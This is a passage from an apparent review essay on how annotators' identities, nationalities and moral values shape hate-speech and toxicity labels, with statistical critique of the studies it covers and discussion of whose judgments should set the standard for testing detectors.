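Part of the contrast with Sap and colleagues comes from the question asked. A person can find a post racist and still want it left up. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed people false headlines and found that even Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed. Their study covered misinformation, but people can make the same distinction with toxic posts. In the survey for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 30% of participants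 would not have removed any of the comments they saw, though one in ten of this group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

The studies also used different material. Solomon and colleagues asked about types of hate speech, whereas Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether a remark about white history month was offensive at all. People may agree that attacks on Black or Jewish people are serious but disagree about whether a given remark is an attack. Party is also a cruder measure than belief, since ratings of the anti-Black posts were less strongly related to political leaning than to racist beliefs.

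Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries about removing hateful posts. Everyone read a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and said they should be punished. The researchers varied only whether the post attacked people for their skin colour or ethnicity, their gender or their sexual orientation. Support for intervention was widespread and varied very little by target. In most of the countries, people on the right were less likely than people on the left to want the post removed or its author suspended. In every country, people who put preventing harm above free speech were more likely to want this.

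These findings fit a difference in strictness, but they come from a single, deliberately extreme post that named no group. Participants read that the victim had a different skin colour from the attacker, so they could have pictured either a Black or a white victim. Results from other research are less uniform. Theocharis and colleagues cite a study by Pradel and colleagues in which threats against LGBTQ people drew more support for moderation than threats against other groups. In another study, by Munzert and colleagues, Americans were more tolerant of hateful speech when it came from their own ideological side.

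For blatant hate speech, changing the political mix of annotators may mostly change how many posts count as removable. For borderline remarks and vulgar language, it can also change which ones do.

### Identity and personal experience

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 US residents, who each rated 20 comments from a pool of 107,620 taken from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. It covered far more people and posts than the work by Sap and colleagues. The researchers deliberately included many comments they expected people to disagree about. They estimated how each trait changed the odds that a participant would rate a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant.

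The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The last column of the table converts odds into percentages, assuming that people in the comparison group flag 30% of comments.

| Participant | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
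| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Personal experience of abuse made more difference than race or ethnicity. People who had been targets flagged more comments, while people who had only seen others attacked flagged fewer, perhaps because they had become used to abuse. However, participants answered questions about these experiences after rating the comments, so the rating task could have influenced what they remembered or counted as toxic.

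The survey found no significant difference between conservatives and liberals, or between men and women. The political result need not contradict Sap and colleagues, because if conservatives object less to prejudice and more to swearing, the two tendencies can cancel out in a mixed set of comments. The survey also compared conservatives with liberals who were equally religious, which removes any effect that politics shares with religion. Sap and colleagues found that women rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation, but a difference on one kind of post need not change how often people flag posts overall.

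*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) used a smaller sample that was more representative of the US population to create POPQUORN, a collection of labels for several language tasks. For the offensiveness task, 262 people matched to the population by sex, age and race rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Men and women again did not differ significantly. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white participants did, while Hispanic participants rated them about 0.30 points lower. The larger survey combined all minorities into one category, which could hide such opposite differences and may partly explain its small figure for race and ethnicity.

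The two studies disagree about age. In the survey, people under 35 flagged more comments than those aged 35 to 44, and people over 44 did not differ from the 35-to-44 group. In POPQUORN, people aged 60 to 64 gave the highest ratings, 0.31 points above the youngest participants, while people in their late twenties and thirties gave lower ratings than the youngest. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be less used to how Reddit users write. An age effect found on one platform might therefore not apply to another.

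POPQUORN's figures for smaller groups are less certain than they look. Each person gave about 50 ratings. The statistical model adjusted for differences between comments but not for individual annotators' habits, so it treated 50 ratings from one strict person much like single ratings from 50 people. In a sample of 262, a minority group may contain only a few dozen people, and a handful with unusual standards can noticeably shift its average.

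Another of the study's findings has a similar problem. The comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project, and white participants' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier annotators were probably mostly white. They may be right, but each comment received fewer than nine ratings on average, and in a representative US sample most of those would come from white people. An average of one or two ratings is noisier than an average of six, and noise lowers a correlation even when two groups hold the same views.

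### When the target matters

In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) examined whether annotators react differently depending on whom a post attacks, which these overall rates don't show. They used about 136,000 labels from some 8,000 annotators in the public version of the data collected for the severity scale. The data record the traits of the annotators and of the people attacked in each of nearly 40,000 posts. Annotators had marked each post as hateful, not hateful or uncertain.

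For every trait, Giorgi and colleagues compared the labels of annotators who had it with the labels that other annotators gave to the same posts. They used two measures:

- Intensity = (H − L) / (H + L), where H is the number of comparisons in which the group chose the more hateful label, and L the number in which it chose the less hateful one. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Prevalence = (H + L) / all comparisons, which is the share of comparisons in which the labels differed.

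If a group rates posts as more hateful than others do in 30 of 100 comparisons, less hateful in 10 and the same in 60, the intensity is 0.5 and the prevalence is 0.4. Both figures are necessary because a group that disagrees with others on only two posts in 100, always in the same direction, has an intensity of 1 but would barely affect a test.

Annotators are sometimes, but not always, more sensitive to hate aimed at their own group. Giorgi and colleagues tested 29 traits and found a significant difference between the targeted group and other annotators for 16 of them. The targeted group flagged more of the hate aimed at it in ten cases and less in six. Most differences were mild, with an intensity of no more than 0.25 in either direction, but they were considerably larger for transgender annotators, older people and Mormons.

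The researchers then tested all 1,950 combinations of annotator trait and target trait and found significant differences in 900 of them (46%). Teenagers and young adults generally flagged less than others, and middle-aged and older people flagged more. Transgender women were especially likely to flag attacks on gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Men generally flagged less than other annotators, but where they disagreed about posts attacking gay people, they leaned strongly towards the more hateful label (intensity 0.74), which a single strictness score for men would not show.

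These results compare groups of annotators with each other, not with an independent standard of who was right. Giorgi and colleagues sometimes write that a group "overestimates" hate, but they only mean that it flagged more than the others. They corrected for the large number of tests but accepted results at a 10% significance level, looser than the usual 5%. The comparisons also do not separate traits that go together, such as age and religion, so they are better evidence of patterns than of their causes.

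One possible reason labels differ is that annotators have different views of the people attacked. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Davani, Atari and colleagues asked 857 US adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Jews, women and liberals. The ratings gave scores for warmth (friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness) and competence (intelligence). The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. The researchers had selected posts on which trained annotators disagreed.

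Participants labelled more posts as hateful when they thought the group more competent. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with 3% more hate labels and about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Warmth had no significant effect. Across the full competence scale, the increase in hate labels adds up to about 23%, which is modest with only seven posts per group. The direction is still worrying because it suggests that the labels may give less protection to groups seen as less competent. Recruiting annotators with varied identities would not necessarily solve this, since people of any background can share a stereotype.

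### Differences between countries

Many English-language hate-speech collections rely on posts from platforms dominated by American users and do not record where their annotators live. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces CREHate, a dataset built to compare labels from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. It contains 980 posts from an existing, mostly North American collection and 150 from each of the other four countries, found by searching for words that local people had suggested. Five annotators from each country read a definition and examples, then labelled each of the 1,580 posts, and the majority view became that country's label.

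All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of posts, but panels of five people often disagree even when nationality makes no difference. To measure this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two mixed-country panels of five from the 25 labels on each post. These mixed panels agreed on about 81% of posts, while panels from two different countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

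Nationality therefore adds about two percentage points of disagreement for an average pair of countries, and seven for the pair that differed most. The unanimity figure needs the same adjustment, because five mixed panels would all agree on only about 61% of posts if they split four to one and three to two as often as the five countries did.

The remaining differences are too large to be due to chance, but they may not all be cultural. Lee and colleagues recruited annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa through one website, and those in the United States and Singapore through two others. Singapore's labels differed most from the rest, and part of that difference could come from who uses the recruitment site there.

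Some disputed posts depend on local knowledge. One British post used "pikey", a slur for Travellers and Roma, and only the Australian panel did not call it hateful. But familiarity doesn't always lead to more flagging. The Australian and British panels called a Singaporean post hateful for complaining that Malays act "holier than thou", while Singapore's own panel did not. Lee and colleagues note that Singapore's population includes Chinese, Malay and Indian people, but they did not balance the panels by ethnicity. The majority on a national panel may therefore not include anyone from the group under attack.

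To explore the reasons for disagreement, two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts whose labels differed between countries. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. These are the researchers' interpretations, since they did not ask the annotators to explain their labels.

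The choice of country also changed a detector's apparent accuracy. GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels but only 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Singapore's annotators agreed less with one another, which makes their majority harder to predict, but this does not seem to explain the whole gap, because on posts where all of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones.

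### Moral values across 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) gathered labels from 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. At least three people from each region rated how offensive they found each of 4,554 English-language comments. Participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), authority, loyalty and purity.

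*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports the regional results from the same data. On a five-point scale that appears to start at 0, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in an East Asian region that includes China to 1.19 in the Arab countries. The differences were significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions and remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender and social status, but the widest gap was only about 0.3 standard deviations. Regional differences were smaller, but did not disappear, among the half of participants who had received a short definition of extremely offensive language.

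Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. One comment blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes and students. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. This disagreement matters for hate-speech tests because they have to include posts about such groups.

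The data do not represent whole countries. Every participant was fluent in English, and the comments came from collections with little about local politics or groups outside the English-speaking world. China had the lowest average rating, but more than two-thirds of its participants were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country. The researchers' regional results held when they excluded the Chinese data.

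Moral values help explain the differences. People who put more weight on care, meaning avoiding harm to others, rated comments as more offensive, and so did those who valued purity, though the effect was smaller. The effects came mainly from how people compared with others in their own country. Someone one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points higher, whereas the country's average had no significant effect. A platform that recruited annotators from many countries could therefore still end up with a narrow range of moral views.

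Sorting people by moral outlook, however, did not produce groups that agreed. Davani and colleagues divided the participants into six clusters by their questionnaire answers and compared these with the eight regions. In six regions, people agreed significantly more with one another than with outsiders. This was true of only one moral cluster, and in another, members agreed less with one another than with outsiders. Agreement was low in every group, and the highest score was only 0.18 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

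National attitudes to free speech also matter for decisions about removal. In the ten-country study, Theocharis and colleagues found comparatively low support for moderation in the United States and much stronger support in France, Brazil and South Africa, although everyone had read a translation of the same extreme post. An American panel might therefore agree with a French one that a post is hateful but be less willing to have it removed.

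## How well identity predicts a person's label

One response to these group differences is a quota that reserves places on an annotator panel for members of particular groups. A few members can represent the rest only if people in the group label similarly, and people within each group can label very differently even when the two groups' averages are clearly different.

Suppose two equal-sized groups rate the same post from 0 to 4, with one averaging 2.4 and the other 2.0. Within each group, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average, is 1.2, so the variance, which is its square, is 1.44. Each group's average lies 0.2 from the overall average of 2.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance. Group membership therefore explains 0.04 of a total variance of 1.48, or about 2.7%. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the group averaging 2.4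 gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

The same difference shows up very reliably in large samples. If a tester draws 100 people from each group, the stricter group will have the higher average about 99% of the time. A large study can therefore show that two groups almost certainly differ, even though knowing a person's group does little to predict that person's label.

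The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a group's average as a fact about its members. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was high, but immigrants themselves were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) apply the warning to annotators. White annotators may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, but that need not be true of any particular white annotator. In the example above, a place reserved for the stricter group would go to someone more lenient than a random member of the other group 41% of the time.

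### Splitting up the variation

Ratings also depend on the post and on each annotator's habits. A multilevel model estimates these influences together:

y = μ + p + g + a + e

- y is the rating that one annotator gives one post, and μ is the average of all ratings.
- p is how far the post's ratings tend to lie above or below μ.
- g is how far the annotator's group tends to lie above or below μ.
- a is how far the annotator tends to lie above or below the rest of the group.
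- e is whatever the other parts leave unexplained.

If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total. Extended to many posts, the invented example might look like this:

| Part | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Post | 0.52 | 26% |
| Group | 0.04 | 2% |
| Annotator | 0.44 | 22% |
| Leftover | 1.00 | 50% |

The annotator and leftover parts make up the 1.44 within each group. The leftover part mixes inconsistency with reactions to particular posts, such as a usually lenient person's strong objection to one insult. To separate the two, testers need people to label the same posts twice.

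*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a similar split in a project where annotators also judged one another's labels. Much of the disagreement came from lasting differences in how strict annotators were and from consistent patterns in who agreed with whom. Ambiguous items alone did not account for most of it.

Leaving out the annotator part, as Pei and Jurgens did with POPQUORN, can greatly overstate how certain a group difference is. If a group of 25 people each rate 50 posts, with the variances in the table, a model that treats their 1,250 ratings as independent gives the group's average a margin of error of about 0.07 points. A model that accounts for the ratings coming from only 25 people gives a margin of about 0.27 points, about four times as wide.

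This may explain why some published effects disappear on reanalysis. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) fitted models with an annotator component to four collections of labels, including POPQUORN, where Pei and Jurgens had found differences by age and race. No annotator trait had a clear effect of its own in POPQUORN or in the data behind the severity scale. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so modest differences may still exist. But testers have less reason to expect that a quota for age or race alone will shift the labels across a whole collection.

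Some combinations of traits did matter. In the severity-scale data, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. The effect of a quota for older people would therefore depend on their politics.

Maurer and colleagues also randomly split the annotators of D3CODE, the 21-country collection, into two demographically similar groups. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both groups, so two panels that fill the same demographic quotas can show different patterns. In the severity-scale data, one apparent religious difference arose by chance from how posts were assigned. Hindu annotators happened to receive many of the posts full of slang and misspellings, and tended to rate them as not hateful.

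### Predicting the labels of particular people

If people's labels vary much with their identity, a model given that identity should predict their labels better. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the large US survey. Their basic model had a separate output for each annotator. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned people to groups at random.

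The model did no better with real groups than with random ones. For women, it scored 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups, on a version of F1 that counts the toxic and non-toxic labels equally. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. None of the differences was significant for any group.

However, this model had already been given about 20 labels from each person, which can reveal more than a demographic category. A tester who fills a quota usually knows a new annotator's identity but not their past labels. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model, on part of a collection of 147,297 labels covering five tasks, including offensiveness. They gave different versions of the model the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education,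 or the text with an ID number for the annotator.

When the training data included a person's other labels, demographics improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID number alone. For people with no labels in the training data, demographics made almost no difference.

The small gain for annotators the model had already seen came mainly from those whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. There was no consistent gain for profiles that many people shared. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individuals and recall how they labelled, without learning how people with those traits label in general. A collection with only 262 offensiveness annotators may also be too small for a model to learn subtle group patterns. Still, the result gives testers little reason to assume that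 four traits tell them a new person's views.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (April 2026), Zhang and Çöltekin reached a more favourable conclusion. They argue that the 2023 design needed more labels per person than the data contained, and that traits are more informative in combination. Their model combined traits such as education, political ideology, age and race, and reached an F1 of 0.725 on hate speech, compared with 0.415 for a model given only the text.

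Most of that gap comes from a weak text-only model. When the researchers processed the posts with either of two other language models, the text-only version scored about 0.70 and theirs about 0.71. On toxicity, their model gained three to four points with those two language models. Even this gain may not be due to demographics alone, because the text-only model was trained on majority labels and theirs on individual ones. Nearly all the annotators in the hate-speech test had also appeared in training, so a rare profile could again have identified an individual annotator. The experiment does not show that demographics would help predict a new annotator's labels.

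*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of predicting people's labels from their past labels on 46 datasets, excluding demographics. The methods were less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with others, but not significantly less accurate for those who had supplied fewer labels. A tester who fills a quota with predicted labels to save the cost of recruiting would therefore tend to get the least accurate predictions for people with unusual views.

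### When annotators disagree with themselves

No method can predict a person's labels perfectly if that person would answer differently on another day. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked 16 US annotators to label 50 posts as offensive or not, and to relabel them two weeks later. Annotators gave the same answer both times 74.4% of the time. Two different people gave the same answer 68.3% of the time, so annotators agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other. An earlier hate-speech study with a similar interval found self-agreement of 74.5%.

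The researchers had chosen posts that divided earlier annotators, and people are probably more consistent on ordinary ones. But the choice of annotators matters most on divisive posts. Self-agreement of 74.4% also limits how well anyone could predict these labels. Even a tester who knew exactly how likely each person was to call each post offensive would be right only 74% to 85% of the time. The low figure applies if the inconsistency was concentrated on a few posts, and the high figure if it was spread evenly.

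If only one annotator from a given group labels a post, the label may reflect that person's passing reaction more than their lasting view, let alone the group's. A quota alone doesn't solve this, but testers can average out much of the inconsistency by having several members of the group label each post.

### Disagreement within communities over reclaimed slurs

The case for recruiting members of a group seems strongest for reclaimed slurs, which outsiders may misread. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities and gave them posts containing a slur that members of their own community have reclaimed. For each slur (the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word), they drew 100 texts from about 12,000 tweets and from existing datasets.

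Annotators answered up to seven questions about each text, including whether the slur was derogatory, whom it targeted and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the text as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

Agreement was low in all three communities. The overall alphas were 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, and they match the averages across the seven questions. Annotators agreed most on whether a slur was derogatory, but even there alpha was only 0.19 to 0.33. For the decision to report a text, the results were:

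| Slur | Annotators | Alpha, author in group | Would report | Alpha, author outside group | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 6 | 0.17 | 24% | −0.06 | 54% |
| f-word | 6 | 0.17 | 29% | 0.24 | 56% |
| b-word | 9 | 0.20 | 41% | 0.25 | 56% |

Annotators' judgments depended heavily on who they were told to imagine had written a text. For the n-word, they would report more than twice as many texts from an outsider as from a member of the group. But even when told whom to imagine as the author, they were far from agreeing on individual texts.

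Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One person linked a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" to Beyoncé, while another found it meaningless. Other posts used the b-word for a dog or the f-word for cigarettes. One annotator was uncomfortable judging texts that also contained slurs against groups they did not belong to. About 12% of the answers about the b-word were missing, not counting an optional question.

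Interviews with seven of the annotators revealed other reasons. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, which they saw as belonging more to cisgender gay men. An interviewee who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs more often than the n-word. Both people interviewed about the b-word first knew it mainly as a misogynistic insult and encountered reclaimed uses only later. A category such as "LGBTQIA+ annotator" therefore includes people who relate to the same word quite differently.

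The study is small, and its participants are unusual. Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people working in artificial intelligence. Of those who began the screening, 61% did not complete the task. The researchers do not claim that the results generalise. They gave annotators no training because they expected people from these networks to understand the importance of careful labelling. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different readings of the questions. Each slur had only six to nine annotators, so one unusual annotator can noticeably change its alpha.

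The study also had no annotators from outside the communities, so it cannot show whether members agree with one another more than with outsiders, or whether they judge these posts more accurately than outsiders on average. It does challenge the practice of taking one or two members' labels as their community's answer.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of how many members a quota would need. If k people label each post and their agreement is α, the expected correlation between their average labels and those of another panel of the same size is:

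kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With α at 0.17, the reliability of a panel's average is 0.55 for six people and 0.80 for 20. The average from a panel of 20 would be fairly stable but could still hide a split within the community.

### Small differences that change a test

A rater's trait can explain little of the variation in ratings overall but much of it on a few posts. Suppose two groups give the same average ratings to 950 of 1,000 posts, but the other 50 attack one of the groups, whose members rate them 2 points higher on average. Across all 1,000 posts, the average difference is only 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group, membership explains less than 0.2% of the variance, so adding it to a prediction model would barely improve the model's overall score. On the 50 posts, membership explains 41% of the variance, and a random member of the targeted group gives a higher rating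 than a random member of the other group about 88% of the time.

Tests on general material can easily miss such effects. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared men and women on four tasks: judging emotion in headlines, word similarity, the sentiment of posts, and whether a writer believed a statement. It found almost no significant differences, and women agreed no more with other women than with men. This suggests a gender quota would change little in those tasks. But none of the tasks involved hate speech, and the headlines had only three male and three female annotators.

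Orlikowski and colleagues expected demographics to help predict labels more when the content is about the annotators' own groups. Maurer and colleagues found some evidence for this in the D3CODE data, where women seemed to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. But in Giorgi and colleagues' comparisons, targeted groups sometimes flagged less than outsiders did, so a tester who adds members of a group should not assume they will always be stricter.

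Even a small difference between groups' average ratings across all posts can change a test's results, because testers usually turn ratings into yes-or-no labels. In the example with averages of 2.4 and 2.0, suppose ratings of 3 or more count as toxic. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 31% of the stricter group's ratings count as toxic, compared with 20% of the other group's. The stricter group therefore produces about 50% more toxic labels, even though group membership explains under 3% of the variance in ratings.

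The effect on a detector's score can be just as large. The detector in the earlier example caught 80 of 100 hateful posts, a recall of 80%. If a panel from a targeted group calls 30 more posts hateful, and the detector missed all of them, its recall falls to 62% (80 of 130).

For such posts, which posts a group's members label matters more than how many members a project recruits. Maurer and colleagues suggest giving posts with slurs against women to many women of different backgrounds, while less controversial posts may need no special panel. A project-wide quota does not guarantee that posts attacking a group reach annotators from that group. If 10% of the annotators are Black and five people chosen at random label each post, about 59% of the posts attacking Black people will have no Black annotator.

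## Choosing whose judgments count

Even a tester who knew how every group would label a post would have to decide whose labels to score a detector against. Xu and Jurgens found that fairness researchers in this field mostly describe how systems treat different groups and seldom argue for how systems should treat them.

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe a range of options from "democratic", where every annotator's view has equal weight, to "expert-driven", where testers ask only people with relevant knowledge, which can include knowledge from living as a member of a group. Testers who take a majority vote among whoever signed up have chosen the democratic end, often without noticing. Fleisig and colleagues want testers to state their choice, because an unstated standard is hard to contest.

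### The public and the people under attack

The argument for using a representative sample of the public is that people should have an equal say. Everyone on a large platform is subject to its rules, so everyone has a claim to help decide what those rules forbid. People who lose a vote can still accept the result if their vote counted as much as anyone else's. Outsiders can also check the sample against a census.

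Projects that simply hire online workers cannot claim that their labels represent the views of the wider public. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, are younger and more often white than the US population. Many projects also don't limit how much one person may label, so a few workers can supply most of the judgments.

Even in a perfectly representative sample, the majority can outvote the people a post attacks. About 13% of Americans are Black. If all of them and 40% of everyone else found a post hateful, 52% of the public would still judge it not hateful. A defender of equal say can reply that democracies protect some rights from majorities. A tester could likewise count a post as hateful when fewer than half of the public do, or give some groups' labels more weight. But the tester would need a reason to do so, and the obvious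 one is that some people have more at stake.

The case for asking members of the targeted group is that they suffer when a detector misses an attack and are more likely to recognise a coded insult. The main objection is that such a group has no single view, as the low agreement over reclaimed slurs showed, and nobody has the authority to speak for all women or all Muslims. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) recommend recruiting annotators with relevant experience but concede that belonging to the group is not necessarily enough.

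One reply is that disagreement within a group is a reason to ask more of its members and report how they split. Doctors also disagree about scans, and hospitals do not ask the public instead. This reply works well for questions of knowledge, such as what an insult means and how people have used it, but less well for deciding how bad a post must be before a site removes it. Someone who understands an insult perfectly has no special authority to set that threshold.

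### Posts that involve several groups

Asking the targeted group also assumes that there is only one. Suppose a gay man writes that all the Muslims on his street are a danger to people like him. He belongs to one protected group and attacks another, and his readers may include gay Muslims, who belong to both. Muslim annotators might consider the post slanderous, while gay annotators might read it as an expression of fear. Muhumuza and colleagues list six targeted communities in HateXplain, so a tester would need six panels even before considering posts that attack two groups at once.

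The identity of a post's author can matter as much as that of its target. Chance and colleagues found that when the n-word appeared in a quotation, their annotators were much more likely to base their decision about reporting the post on whether its author was Black. A tester who doesn't know who wrote a post cannot apply that standard.

The argument from harm applies to authors as well as targets. Targets are harmed when a detector misses an attack, and authors are harmed when it flags a harmless post. If being harmed by errors gives people a claim to set the standard, both groups have one. With reclaimed slurs, targets and authors often belong to the same community, but in the example of the frightened neighbour they belong to different ones.

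### Specialists, moderators and courts

Historians of racism and activists who monitor hate groups may recognise an old slander in new wording, or coded language that most members of the targeted group have never seen. Cercas Curry and colleagues want such people, including feminist scholars and campaigning organisations, involved at every stage of labelling. Critics can object that people who choose this work may share political views, and so may judge one side's rhetoric more harshly.

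Testers can reduce this risk by asking specialists for reasons as well as labels. If an activist says that a number is a neo-Nazi code, anyone can look for examples of its use, whatever the activist's politics, but there is no similar way to check a claim that a criticism of immigration policy is hateful. Specialists are therefore better placed to explain a post than to decide alone what counts as hate speech.

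Detailed guidelines help trained moderators label posts consistently. But their labels also reflect every choice the policy's writers made, so they cannot be used to detect unfairness in the policy itself. This doesn't matter if a platform only wants to know whether its detector follows the policy.

Moderators' past decisions are less suitable as a record of what posts contain. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people were less likely to say that something broke a rule than that it had the features the rule described. For example, they might agree that an outfit fits a description but hesitate to say that it breaks a dress code. A moderator who knows that a "yes" will remove someone's post may also hesitate.

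Courts and appeal bodies add accountability because they usually hear arguments, give reasons and work under rules that others can inspect, and a higher court can often correct them. But they decide too few cases to label a test set, and a court has authority only within its own jurisdiction. In *Dignity and Defamation* (2010), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron quotes a Danish law against statements that threaten, insult or degrade people for their race or origin. The British law he quotes also requires that the speaker intended to stir up racial hatred or was likely to do so. A racial insult that would stir up no hatred could therefore break the Danish law but not the British one. *The Harm in Hate Speech* (Leiter, 2012), a review of Waldron's later book of the same name, points out that such regulation is unconstitutional in the United States. American courts therefore supply no general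 line between hateful and acceptable speech for a detector to follow.

These limits make rulings more useful for training annotators than for replacing them. A tester can include decided cases in the guidelines and check whether annotators reach the same results.

### The community where a post appears

Annotators usually read posts written for a different audience. Fleisig and colleagues draw on work by Thylstrup and Talat, who argue that annotators act as intermediaries. A detector trained on their labels learns how they understood a post, which may differ from what its author meant or how its intended readers understood it. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Patton and colleagues in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Asking members of the forum where a post appeared to label it would bring the labels closer to how people in that conversation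 understood it.

A forum's members may also share a prejudice. If everyone on a site despises Roma people, a panel of its users will approve posts that express that contempt, and no Roma will be on the panel to object. Local norms are a good basis for judging how members speak to one another, including how much they swear, but a weak one for judging what members publish about outsiders.

Some developers would avoid the choice by giving each user a personal detector. Fleisig and colleagues reply that developers would still have to decide when personalisation is appropriate. A personal filter can spare a Roma user from reading an attack, but the user's neighbours, employer and classmates may still read it.

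### What changes when the annotators change

In 2016 Waseem compared labels from activists with labels from amateurs recruited without any selection. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the amateurs were more likely than the feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel content as racist or sexist. Calling this mislabeling treats the activists' answers as correct, but the comparison shows only that the amateurs flagged posts that the activists did not.

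Goyal and colleagues criticise the study for treating feminists and antiracists as one group, since a person can know a lot about sexism and little about racism. A detector trained on expert labels can still be biased. They also point to one that flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of those in language associated with white users.

Their own experiment tested the effect of annotators' identity rather than their expertise. They formed three pools of US annotators aged 18 to 35: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Five people from each pool labelled each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the researchers chose the rest without regard to either group.

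The table shows the odds that each pool would apply a label, relative to the control pool. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool called 10% of comments identity attacks, an odds ratio of 1.10 would mean the LGBTQ pool called about 11% identity attacks. The odds ratios for threats are larger, but the pools seldom disagreed strongly about threats.

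A small average difference between annotator pools can hide large differences on individual comments that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The specialised pool's rating was higher about as often as it was lower. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the averages were equal. Goyal and colleagues conclude that comments about a group need annotators from that group.

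The numbers alone are weaker evidence than they appear, because averages of five ratings vary a lot by chance. If people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two panels of five from the same pool will differ by at least a point on more than a tenth of comments. People within any pool may also disagree about comments on race and sexuality. Comparing two halves of a larger control pool would have shown how much of the 12% was due to chance.

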